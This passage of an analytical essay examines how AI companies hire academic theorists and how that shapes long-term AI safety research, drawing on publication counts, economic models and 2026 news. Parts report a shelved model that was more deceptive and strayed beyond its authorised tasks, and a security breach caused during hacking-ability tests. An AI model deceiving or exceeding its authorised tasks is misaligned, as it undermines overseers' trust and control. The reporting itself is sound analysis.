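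The two estimates come from different data and agree fairly well, but they share two weaknesses. New professors have to publish to get tenure, so they are a demanding comparison group. Researchers may also publish unusually many papers just before a move to attract offers, in which case their output would fall somewhat even if they stayed. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year to these moves, but warn that the true number could be higher or lower.

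The evidence is mixed on how joining a company affects the quality of researchers' work. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that their work becomes less novel and has less impact. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined top companies became less likely to write anything that others cited, but more likely to write an AI paper that ranked among the most-cited 10%. A company can give a few researchers the means to do very influential work and let them publish it, as Microsoft did with µP, while most of their colleagues publish little.

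Theorists who publish fewer papers after joining a company may still be working on the same problems and writing internal reports. Researchers elsewhere lose the benefit of their work either way. This loss could matter more in a field of a few dozen people than in computer vision, where another group would probably publish something similar within months.

### The departures of 2026

The earnings records end in 2021 and the career profiles in 2023. Since then, the news has been full of professors joining AI companies. In July 2026, The Information reported a rise in departures, which 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, summarised for Chinese readers. Another Chinese report, 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), covers Anthropic's recruits. The professors they name include:

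| Professor | Main field | Company | When in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahul Jain | Reinforcement learning | Google DeepMind | March, on sabbatical |
| Chad Jones | Economics | Anthropic | June, on leave |
| Anton Korinek | Economics | Anthropic | By August |
| Maissam Barkeshli | Theoretical physics | Anthropic | July |
| Bo Li | Machine learning and security | Meta | July |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Machine learning | Meta | July |
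| Jelani Nelson | Theory of algorithms | Anthropic | July |

Barkeshli matters most here because he has worked on deep learning theory. He and his student Dayal Kalra studied how the learning rate affects early training, including sharpness, and why it helps to start with a low rate and raise it gradually. The Chinese summary does not mention what he will do at Anthropic. Nelson, who led Berkeley's computer science division, is also a theorist, but he is known for algorithms that process large amounts of data with little memory.

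Journalists chose these names because they are prominent, so the table can't show what proportion of professors left or which subjects lost the most. It does show that companies now recruit well beyond machine learning. 爱范儿 reports that Anthropic has been hiring physicists, economists and philosophers, and that OpenAI has been hiring people who studied black holes, string theory and pure mathematics. *AI poaching*, a Washington Post story reprinted in Jewish World Review, reports the moves of three economics professors to Google and Anthropic, and of the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to OpenAI's safety division.

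To ease the shortage, AI safety would have to recruit many of its new theorists from physics and mathematics, but AI companies now recruit there too and can offer far more money. Until recently, when a safety group tried to persuade a string theorist to study neural networks, the theorist's main alternative was usually to stay in string theory.

It is hard to establish how many professors AI companies have drawn away. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, an average of 14 a year, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. The Atlantic made a rough count in 2026 and found at least 80 current or former professors at four AI companies, as 爱范儿 reports. The Atlantic's count includes people from many subjects who arrived over several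 years, so the two counts don't give a growth rate. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, says that departures have risen sharply this year.

Jones and Jain are formally on leave, and such arrangements might limit the damage if people returned with new knowledge. Gonzalez hopes for this kind of exchange but expects most colleagues on sabbatical at AI companies to stay there. He says it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with graduate students who have very little equipment. The older figures partly support his expectation, since most people who left academia stayed in industry for at least five years.

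Sarah Soule, dean of the Stanford business school where Jones teaches, has also said she worries about losing professors. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) lists computing power, data and the prospect of public share sales as the attractions.

Professors can also work for a university and a company at once. In the records that Akcigit and colleagues used, which miss most consulting, the share of academic AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used to let established academics keep a university post part-time. Professors in Fortune's report disagreed about whether this had become rarer. A joint post could be good for theory, because the university would keep a supervisor and the theorist would get access to large models.

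### What became of some well-known theorists

The careers of people who wrote well-known works of theory illustrate the possibilities, though they are not a representative sample. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) gave the lazy limit its standard mathematical description. *Tensor Programs* is the series of papers that led Yang to µP. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022) is a textbook that uses methods from physics to analyse networks of large but finite width.

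The last column of the table gives each person's most recent post up to about 2025, and some may have moved again.

| Work | Theorist | Employer at the time | Later employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Tangent Kernel* | Arthur Jacot | EPFL, Lausanne | New York University |
| *Neural Tangent Kernel* | Franck Gabriel | Imperial College London and EPFL | University of Lyon 1 |
| *Neural Tangent Kernel* | Clément Hongler | EPFL | EPFL |
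| *Tensor Programs* | Greg Yang | Microsoft | xAI |
| *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* | Daniel Roberts | MIT and Salesforce | OpenAI |
| *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* | Sho Yaida | Facebook | Meta (Facebook's new name) |
| *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* | Boris Hanin | Princeton | Princeton |

Four of the seven stayed at universities. The other three worked for companies, but none of them simply left a university for one. Yang and Yaida were already company researchers when they did the work in the table, and Roberts worked partly in industry. Simon and his co-authors also mostly work outside companies, though Imbue funds Simon's research.

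The three company researchers then worked on different things. Yaida kept publishing theory, including rules for choosing a network's settings as it grows. Yang helped found xAI in 2023, and when it launched he wrote that a theory of large neural networks would be central to its progress. He evidently did not see the move as giving up theory, although people at a new company have little time for it. Roberts changed subject most clearly, and has worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

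None of the seven was known mainly for AI safety before these moves, so their careers aren't evidence that companies take people from long-term safety research. They do show that a university career in deep learning theory is possible despite the pay gap, and that companies have paid for some of the best theory. Many of the seven stayed in the subject, which is evidence against the view that commercial AI removes all the good theorists from it.

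However, famous theorists are the ones companies did not draw away early in their careers. Miserocchi and colleagues found that the pull was strongest on students and postdocs, and a student who gave up a theory thesis in 2019 for a job in product development would not be in the table. Finding such people would take a list of everyone who started a theory PhD in a given year. Barkeshli is a clearer example of a theorist leaving a university for an AI company than any of the seven, but the press covered him because he left and did not cover theorists who turned down similar offers that summer.

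## Do commercial incentives change which safety questions are studied?

Researchers can leave theory without leaving AI safety. Someone who meant to study how features form during training may end up building a tool that corrects a chatbot's unwanted behavior, because her employer wants one or the experience will help her get her next job. She still counts as an interpretability researcher, so records of people leaving the field will not include her.

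### What freedom costs a company

In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) model what research a company will pay for. They assume that scientists like to choose their own problems and will accept lower pay for the freedom to do so. Universities give them that freedom, so a company that tells them what to work on has to pay them more.

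A project in this model is a series of steps, and it earns nothing unless every step succeeds. At each step a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability $p$, or a more interesting one that does nothing for the product. A free scientist prefers the practical approach with probability $\alpha$. If success at this step is worth $V$, and pay is $w_C$ at the company and $w_U$ at the university, the expected gain is $pV - w_C$ at the company and $\alpha pV - w_U$ at the university. The company does better when

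$$(1-\alpha)\,pV > w_C - w_U$$

The left side is what the company gains by making sure the scientist takes the practical approach, and the right side is the extra pay. Suppose the practical approach has a 0.5 chance of success, a free scientist has a 0.4 chance of choosing it, and the company pays 1 unit more than the university. Directing the scientist adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the chance of success, so the gain exceeds the extra pay only if success is worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3 units.

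Early steps often fail this test, because success at one of them only earns the right to try the next. Take a three-step project whose product would be worth 20, with pay of 0.5 at the university and 1.5 at the company. We can work backwards from the last step, since the value of success at each step is the best expected gain from the step after it:

| Steps left | Value of success at this step | Expected gain at the company | Expected gain at the university |
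|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 2.75 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.75 | −0.125 | 0.05 |

A company that had to do all three steps would never start, but a university can do the first and hand the rest to a company. Aghion and colleagues prove that the reverse order, a company first and a university later, is never best, even if the chance of success varies from step to step. With a fourth step at the beginning, this project would lose money at the university too. Research that far from a product needs a funder with a reason besides profit to pay for it, such as a government or a charity.

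The model also predicts that companies will drop basic research that branches off from their products. An idea may lead both to a quick product and to slower basic research that would be worth more in the end. That research can be the better investment at university wages but may not be worth doing at company wages.

In this model, research is "early" if it is far from producing income, regardless of how abstract it is. By this measure, µP is late research and work on the learning coefficient of a language model is early. The model therefore predicts that companies will hire some theorists and have them work on methods like µP.

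The model fits AI only loosely. It treats the pay gap as compensation for lost freedom, and Aghion and colleagues cite a study of biologists' job offers that put this gap at roughly 20–30%. The much larger gaps in AI probably also reflect companies bidding against one another. The model also assumes that the owner of an idea can collect all the value it creates. Most of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would go to people who pay the company nothing, so companies have another reason to neglect such research. Someone still has to take the early steps in research, but Transformer reports that safety research has increasingly moved from universities to AI companies and better-resourced non-profits.

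Some companies do give researchers freedom. Aghion and colleagues mention that Google and 3M let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. In an extension of the model, a manager must make an effort to learn enough to direct a scientist, which becomes more worthwhile as the project gets closer to making money. By this logic, an interpretability team could lose the freedom to choose its own problems once its tools became commercially useful.

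### The rocket analogy

AI companies publish a lot of interpretability research, which is odd if they leave early research to universities. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, which companies use to make chatbots helpful, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability. Only two were about safety by design, which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways.

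*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 post by a writer called plex, compares interpretability research to the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Plex suspects that interpretability has a similar second use, because companies that can see inside their models can find inefficiencies and build better products. The researchers work with more enthusiasm because they believe they are saving the world. Plex advises them to ask who will cite their work, rather than whether they can imagine a good use for it.

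Readers disputed the history. One pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went to launch vehicles, and that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets rather than the military adapting NASA's. Another thought the main purpose was to impress neutral countries. Plex conceded that most of NASA's work had no direct use in war, but doubted that its budget would have been as large without the overlap.

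The Apollo analogy may work better than plex intended if Apollo was mainly for prestige. One reader suggested that safety research helps companies attract talent and look responsible to regulators. Delaney and colleagues also expect interpretability research to impress technical recruits but do little for a company's reputation with customers. They add that Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so the topic's popularity may owe more to Anthropic's history and values than to incentives common to all companies.

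The more serious objection was that interpretability had not helped to build better products. One participant did not think anyone had ever used it to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. Plex's main counterexample was Hyena, an alternative to the attention mechanism in transformers that takes less compute, whose designers had used benchmarks from mechanistic interpretability. The participant replied that a paper introducing a new technique is poor evidence that the technique is any good. Delaney and colleagues also cite work by the team behind Hyena when they argue that interpretability could make AI systems more useful, so the two sources provide little independent support for each other.

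Another reader argued that interpretability helps in ways that are hard to trace. The work of Chris Olah, a founder of the field, shaped how many people think about neural networks, much as a good textbook shapes how students think about algebra. But companies have little reason to pay for benefits that spread to everyone and can't be attributed to any particular work. If this is the main way interpretability helps, commercial incentives do not explain its popularity very well.

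A company may pay for research that it only hopes will be useful, so a poor record doesn't settle why the company funded it. The sceptical participant expected interpretability to start helping with capabilities as it improved, though perhaps less than working on capabilities directly. They also thought company leaders found interpretability much more appealing than philosophical work on alignment, but much less appealing than training on human feedback.

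An interpretability researcher has since argued that reverse-engineering circuits is likely to bring little commercial benefit, just as someone who wants to improve a country's economy would do better to study interest rates and tariffs than to get to know a random set of citizens very well. Useful ideas about training have likewise come from studying aggregate behaviour, such as how best to divide computing power between a model's size and its data. This argument may reassure people who study circuits, but it should worry deep learning theorists, because learning mechanics studies aggregate behaviour. A theory of training could attract more commercial interest than circuits do, as µP already has.

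One participant in the debate guessed that at AI companies, less than half of the funding for safety staff who focus on preventing an AI takeover has a directly commercial justification. The guess was based on personal experience and a sense of what these teams work on, and even if it is right, the commercial share could still be large. The same participant was sympathetic to the view that much of what companies call safety work exists for commercial reasons and does very little about takeover. Some researchers knowingly choose work that will go into a product, while others drift towards it because their organisation gives more support to useful projects.

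### Skills for another job

Another participant thought the main commercial incentive affected job-seekers. Newcomers who learn mechanistic interpretability also learn to run experiments on large models, a skill that other employers value. If their safety careers fail, they can still find well-paid engineering work. The participant was confident that a non-trivial fraction of young alignment researchers choose interpretability partly for this reason. The participant also believed that Anthropic and Google DeepMind like to support this training because they know how to judge the work and because the people they hire may later move to capabilities research.

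The incentive to gain experience with large models can be strong even for someone who hopes to stay in safety research. Suppose a newcomer sees a 40% chance that she will have to leave the field, and expects that this experience would then raise her pay by $50,000 a year. The experience is worth $20,000 a year to her on average.

The person who had estimated the commercial share of funding found it plausible that people enter interpretability to build skills, but doubted that Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers in order to move them into capabilities posts later. They found it more plausible that Anthropic had this in mind when hiring juniors. The remedy depends on who is choosing the topics and why. If companies choose them, outside money could pay for other work, but if newcomers choose them as insurance against failure, they need some assurance that a theorist can find another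 job.

The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who already like engineering may prefer interpretability. Others said its projects are easier to explain to academics, which adds to the attraction of quick results. In a later review of the post, plex still mostly stood by the claim that interpretability has strong potential to boost capabilities, but acknowledged that training for ordinary jobs could also explain its popularity.

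The need to build career capital probably still discourages students from choosing theory, but less than it once did. An employer learns little about a candidate's engineering from a proof about an idealised network. But AI companies have begun to hire physicists and pure mathematicians, so mathematical ability is becoming valuable career capital too. The students who lose most by choosing theory are those who do competent work but produce neither a striking theorem nor much code.

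### Interpretability for sale

Since 2024, it has become easier to argue that interpretability has commercial value, because companies now sell it. The best-known is Goodfire. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital interviewed its chief executive, Eric Ho, in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. According to the firm's summary, interpretability will help people choose training data, debug models, check their safety and customise them. Goodfire has also applied its methods to a model trained on DNA by the Arc Institute, a research organisation. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* describes the goal as moving from "powerful-but-unreliable AI to intentionally designed systems".

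Better training data and easier customisation would improve a product, so plex was right that people would see a commercial use for interpretability. But a company's account of its own product does not show that its methods work better than simpler ones. In Google DeepMind's tests, sparse autoencoders mostly did not outperform simpler methods, though Chan says they have found some commercial use. The objection that interpretability has contributed little to capabilities is weaker than in 2024, but nobody has clearly refuted it.

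A market may also affect which kind of interpretability researchers do. A customer who wants to fix a faulty model has no use for a theorem about why features form. Companies also help set the field's agenda. Potts mentions that Goodfire and Anthropic organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers in August 2025 on the next five years of interpretability.

According to one OpenAI researcher, the company explicitly encourages safety work that also helps with capabilities, and colleagues are generally confused by the view that safety work should avoid doing so. The researcher has never met resistance when publishing on catastrophic risks, though someone else reported meeting it on several projects at OpenAI. The researcher does expect fewer promotions and less respect for choosing alignment problems that matter in the long run. The researcher ignores these incentives, but most people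 would find that unpleasant.

Incentives can also affect groups outside companies. In early 2023, members of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them room to write out their thoughts. They published nothing about these ideas and worked instead on a theory of agents made up of other agents. One member believes that pursuing the language model ideas might have made the group larger and its members richer and more famous. Instead, the group had trouble keeping people and finding funding until 2026, when its funding increased. This is one person's account of what might have happened, and theory can be hard to fund for other reasons, but researchers do get very little credit for ideas they decide not to pursue.

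### What companies publish

Commercial incentives don't seem to simply drive out safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that companies devote a larger share of their work to it than universities do. The study covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. Strauss, Moure and colleagues used a language model to help classify the papers, and counted 1,178 as research on safety and reliability.

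| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 795 | 383 |
| The same, adjusted for authorship | 438 | 255 |
| Share of all generative AI papers, adjusted | 12% | 16% |

The adjustment gives each institution credit for its share of a paper's authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half of it.

Company researchers wrote especially often about alignment and model testing. Their alignment work counts against the view that companies care only about capabilities, but it isn't proof that they put long-term safety first. Strauss and colleagues include making AI systems functional and helpful to users under alignment, and that also helps sales. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour the parts of alignment research that are ready to use, such as training on human feedback, over speculative methods such as having two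 AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

Strauss and colleagues worry mainly about a different gap, the shortage of research on high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with these topics. After adjusting for authorship, they counted 53 university papers on medical contexts and 9 from companies. They argue that companies have financial and reputational reasons to avoid studying harms from products already on sale. They also blame a philosophy that puts speculative catastrophes ahead of present problems. plex, by contrast, worries that companies neglect the most dangerous future systems. Both could be right if companies mostly support work that improves the next model.

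The counts are weak evidence about theory. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", so they could easily have missed a paper on the training of simple linear networks. Neither they nor Delaney and colleagues give deep learning theory a separate category. Both counts also depend on what companies choose to publish. The closest evidence for a gap in theory is therefore the two papers on safety by design. Delaney and colleagues expect that approach to progress slowly without support from governments, charities or universities.

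### Work that would happen anyway

Suppose a company would pay for ten safety projects because they help its business. If a charity pays for three of them, the company can fund just the other seven, and ten projects still get done. If the charity instead pays for three projects that no company wants, thirteen get done. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses similar reasoning to argue that funding work an AI company might produce within a couple of months is much less useful than it looks, because it adds little to what would have happened without it.

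The essay argues that this matters more than it used to, because companies once had little commercial reason to work on anything relevant to catastrophic risk. That changed after OpenAI, while testing its own models' hacking abilities, accidentally caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Companies now have stronger incentives to prevent such incidents. The essay also argues that preventing small, visible failures may remove the warnings that would have led governments to act. Both objections mostly don't apply to ambitious alignment research, because companies are unlikely to do it on their own and it prevents few accidents in the near future.

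A company won't always cut one project for each one a charity funds, because it may not have enough qualified staff to do all ten, and published research can help its competitors too. Who does the work also matters, and the essay supports having people who care about catastrophic risk on company safety teams because others might hide a problem well enough to pass a test without fixing it.

The argument still makes a change of topic more costly than it appears. A theorist who switches to commercially useful safety work gives up research that probably nobody else will do and takes up research that somebody else probably would. Whether the switch is a mistake depends on how likely the theory was to succeed. Suppose a practical tool has a 50% chance of working, and an 80% chance that a company would soon have built it anyway. A theory project has a 10% chance of working and only a 5% chance that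 a company would have done it. If the two would be equally valuable, their expected counterfactual effects are almost the same:

$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10 \qquad\qquad 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

Someone who thinks the theory has only a 2% chance of succeeding should build the tool, even though a company would probably have built it anyway. Someone who accepts the 10% estimate but thinks a successful theory would be worth ten times as much as the tool should keep working on the theory.

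## Is a theorist who joins an AI company lost to long-term safety research?

A theorist who wants to keep working on the theory can join an AI company's safety team and remain a safety researcher, at least by job title. Long-term safety research may still lose her, depending on what she works on a year later, whether anyone outside the company can read her results, who would have taken the new job if she hadn't, and who fills her old one.

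### Reasons to go

The best-known recruit of 2026 is Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. In July he won the Fields Medal for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture, and minutes later he announced that he would join OpenAI's safety division. He had worried about AI for some time, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on futures in which AI kills most or all people. Nichols (2026) reports in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* that Tsimerman considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks a machine learning lab is the best place for him to work on it.

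According to *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026), he wants to keep using mathematics, applying its formal language and methods of verification to evaluating AI systems and understanding their decisions. This work differs from developing a theory of how networks train, but it requires much of the same ability.

AI companies can offer a theorist resources that few other employers have. Frazier and his co-author, Bharat Chandar, argue against joining, but they describe the attraction well. OpenAI's researchers use models months before the public does, and the company estimates that its AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. With that much help, a theorist could test many more conjectures on much larger networks. She would also have far more colleagues than in any small theory group.

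Companies can also act on what their researchers find. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the company scrapped the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly confirmed the decision.

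Outside researchers could hardly have stopped that release, because they did not have the model. But the reported problems were in the model's behaviour, and nothing suggests that anyone needed a theory of deep learning to find them. OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem, because it released a successor in November. The decision is good evidence that people who test models can change what a company does, but weaker evidence that a theorist could. Theory might matter more as models get better at recognising tests, because researchers will then be less able to rely on behaviour alone.

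Some researchers have also influenced company policy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. But OpenAI attributes its policy positions to what it sees in its own technology, and executives had other reasons to change course, including a public backlash against AI.

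Curi attributes this influence to scarcity, because the companies need the best machine learning researchers to build better models and there are very few of them. A theorist whose work does not improve the next model would probably have less influence, unless she were as famous as Tsimerman.

A simpler argument for joining doesn't depend on anyone's fame. The companies will train the most powerful models, and if nobody there understands alignment research, nobody will be able to apply a good theory when someone develops one.

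### Reasons to stay away

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, disagrees with these arguments. In October 2026 he wrote an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. Bengio (2026) grants that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He asks people who truly prioritise safety to leave the companies.

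His objection applies even to a theorist who does excellent work. She could make a catastrophe more likely if her employer uses her results to release a more capable model sooner, or if her presence reassures regulators who would otherwise have acted. The letter does not show how often this happens. Safety work did delay one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, although Jasper Jackson argued in Transformer that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to decide.

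Bengio also has jobs to fill at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, but says that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people. He therefore has an interest in researchers taking his advice, but the advice is also more practical because he is offering them jobs.

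Frazier and Chandar worry about who will be able to check the companies. They describe a "Silicon Tower" that increasingly concentrates expertise in AI, and say that friends and colleagues have left posts at universities including their own, Stanford and Texas. If a company says it has a mathematical argument that its new model is safe, a government that wants a second opinion needs someone who can follow the mathematics and doesn't work for the company or a rival. If only a few dozen people in the world qualify, a few job offers could leave the government with nobody suitable to ask.

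Staying at a university doesn't guarantee independence. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, says that most people on his old office floor at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day. He thinks this possibility alone can narrow what academics study and recommend. Casper has publicly ruled out ever working for a big technology company, which few other researchers have done.

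Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was the most publicised departure of the year. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He worked on making models more capable, so no safety team lost him when he joined Anthropic or when he left. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety.

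In an interview with Mills (2026) for the Axios report *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners. One fact supports his credibility: he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed even though the two men apparently agreed about the danger, and their jobs may help explain why they chose differently. Leaving a capabilities team ends a researcher's contribution to the thing he fears, but leaving an alignment team also ends his work on a solution.

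### A year later

A theorist who joins a company to work on long-term safety may find after a year that the job has changed. OpenAI has broken up one such team. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured.

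The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never gave the team the share of computing power it had promised.

The table follows eight of the twelve people who wrote the team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

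| Researcher | What they did next |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Joined Anthropic to lead alignment research |
| Collin Burns | Joined Anthropic |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Joined Anthropic |
| Pavel Izmailov | Joined Anthropic, later New York University |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Founded an investment fund |
| Leo Gao | Stayed at OpenAI, in interpretability |
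| Bowen Baker | Stayed at OpenAI, working on monitoring models' reasoning |

OpenAI had dismissed Izmailov and Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak in April 2024, before the team broke up. Only Aschenbrenner gave up AI research. The break-up therefore seems to have hurt OpenAI more than the field, and Anthropic gained the most. But most of these researchers stayed in industry even after their team broke up, and nobody in the table went straight to a university or a non-profit.

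Superalignment's researchers mainly ran experiments, and an experimenter can take a half-finished project to a new employer fairly easily, since competitors have similar models and equipment. A theorist needs little more than her notes and a contract that lets her keep using the ideas, so in that way she can move even more easily. But a ten-year theory project would have to survive several reorganisations like Superalignment's, and each new manager would have to agree that it was worth continuing.

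She might also lose the job. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026, and they and the company disagree about why. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the security breach at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

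According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the three researchers' dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up.

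*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports their differing accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

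Without the details, outsiders can't tell who is right. None of the three was dismissed from a theory post, and someone who studies the geometry of loss functions handles fewer secrets than someone who investigates a security breach. Still, the case gives a theorist reason to be cautious about warning outsiders of a flaw in her employer's safety argument, while a tenured professor could publish the same warning without asking permission.

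Tsimerman joined OpenAI only a few months ago, so his work after a year there won't be clear until the second half of 2027. He is on leave from Toronto and could go back. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, compared his appointment to hiring Lionel Messi as a project manager. If OpenAI asks him mainly to coordinate, advise or lend prestige, the field will gain much less mathematics than people would expect from the headlines.

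### What outsiders get to read

Researchers publish far fewer papers on average after they move to industry, but safety teams have published some substantial theory. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, addresses a problem with debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge. A dishonest system can break a false claim into so many parts that its honest opponent would need an impossible amount of computation to find the faulty one. The three theorists designed new debate rules and proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest system can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

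Anthropic's interpretability team published a more geometrical result the same year. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines how a language model determines where to break a line of text. The team found that the model represents the number of characters as a position on a curve that twists through several dimensions, and gave a mathematical argument for why this shape is efficient. The result bears on when a network's features correspond to simple directions, a question deep learning theorists care about.

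The first paper is theoretical computer science, the second explains a model after training, and neither is a theory of how networks train. Company researchers such as Sho Yaida at Meta and Greg Yang at Microsoft did work closer to learning mechanics, but they were not mainly working on AI safety. The published record therefore shows that safety teams sometimes support mathematics, but it gives theorists who study training less reason to expect a place on one.

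When a company does publish, theorists elsewhere can build on the result. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, for example, the Superalignment team studied whether people could supervise an AI system more capable than themselves, using a weak model in place of the people. After training on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 did considerably better than that model on language tasks.

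A few months later Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explained part of this with a short theorem. Let $t$ be the correct answers, $w$ the weak model's answers and $g$ the answers the strong model gives after training on $w$. Write $\|a-b\|^2$ for the average squared difference between two sets of answers. Then under some simplifying assumptions

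$$\|g-t\|^2 \le \|w-t\|^2 - \|g-w\|^2$$

The strong model can represent only some functions, and training picks the one, $g$, closest to the weak model, $w$. If the strong model can also represent the correct function, $t$, and any average of two functions it can represent, then the lines from $g$ to $w$ and from $g$ to $t$ meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem. For example, if the weak model's average squared error is 0.25 and the average squared difference between the two models' answers is 0.10, the strong model's average squared error is at most 0.15.

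A supervisor can measure the difference between the two models without knowing the correct answers, as people would have to do with a system more capable than themselves. The assumptions are strong, and a deceptive model might not satisfy them. But two of the three theorists were at Stanford, and they could explain the effect only because OpenAI had published it.

Companies do withhold some research. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He didn't name the companies. Carson chairs a political group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies, so he is not an obvious opponent of the industry. Theorems about wide networks rarely embarrass an employer directly, as policy findings can, but they might reveal how to train a model more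 cheaply, which would give a company a different reason to hide them.

Researchers may eventually be able to study a company's best models without joining it. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. They include METR and Goodfire, the interpretability company. The three dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR, but it has not done so.

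They had also feared that outside auditors would get much less access, and the evidence supports this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The programme also has its own rules on cooling-off periods and on when assessors may publish. It is meant to evaluate particular models, so a theorist would have to persuade one of the four organisations that her question was part of that job.

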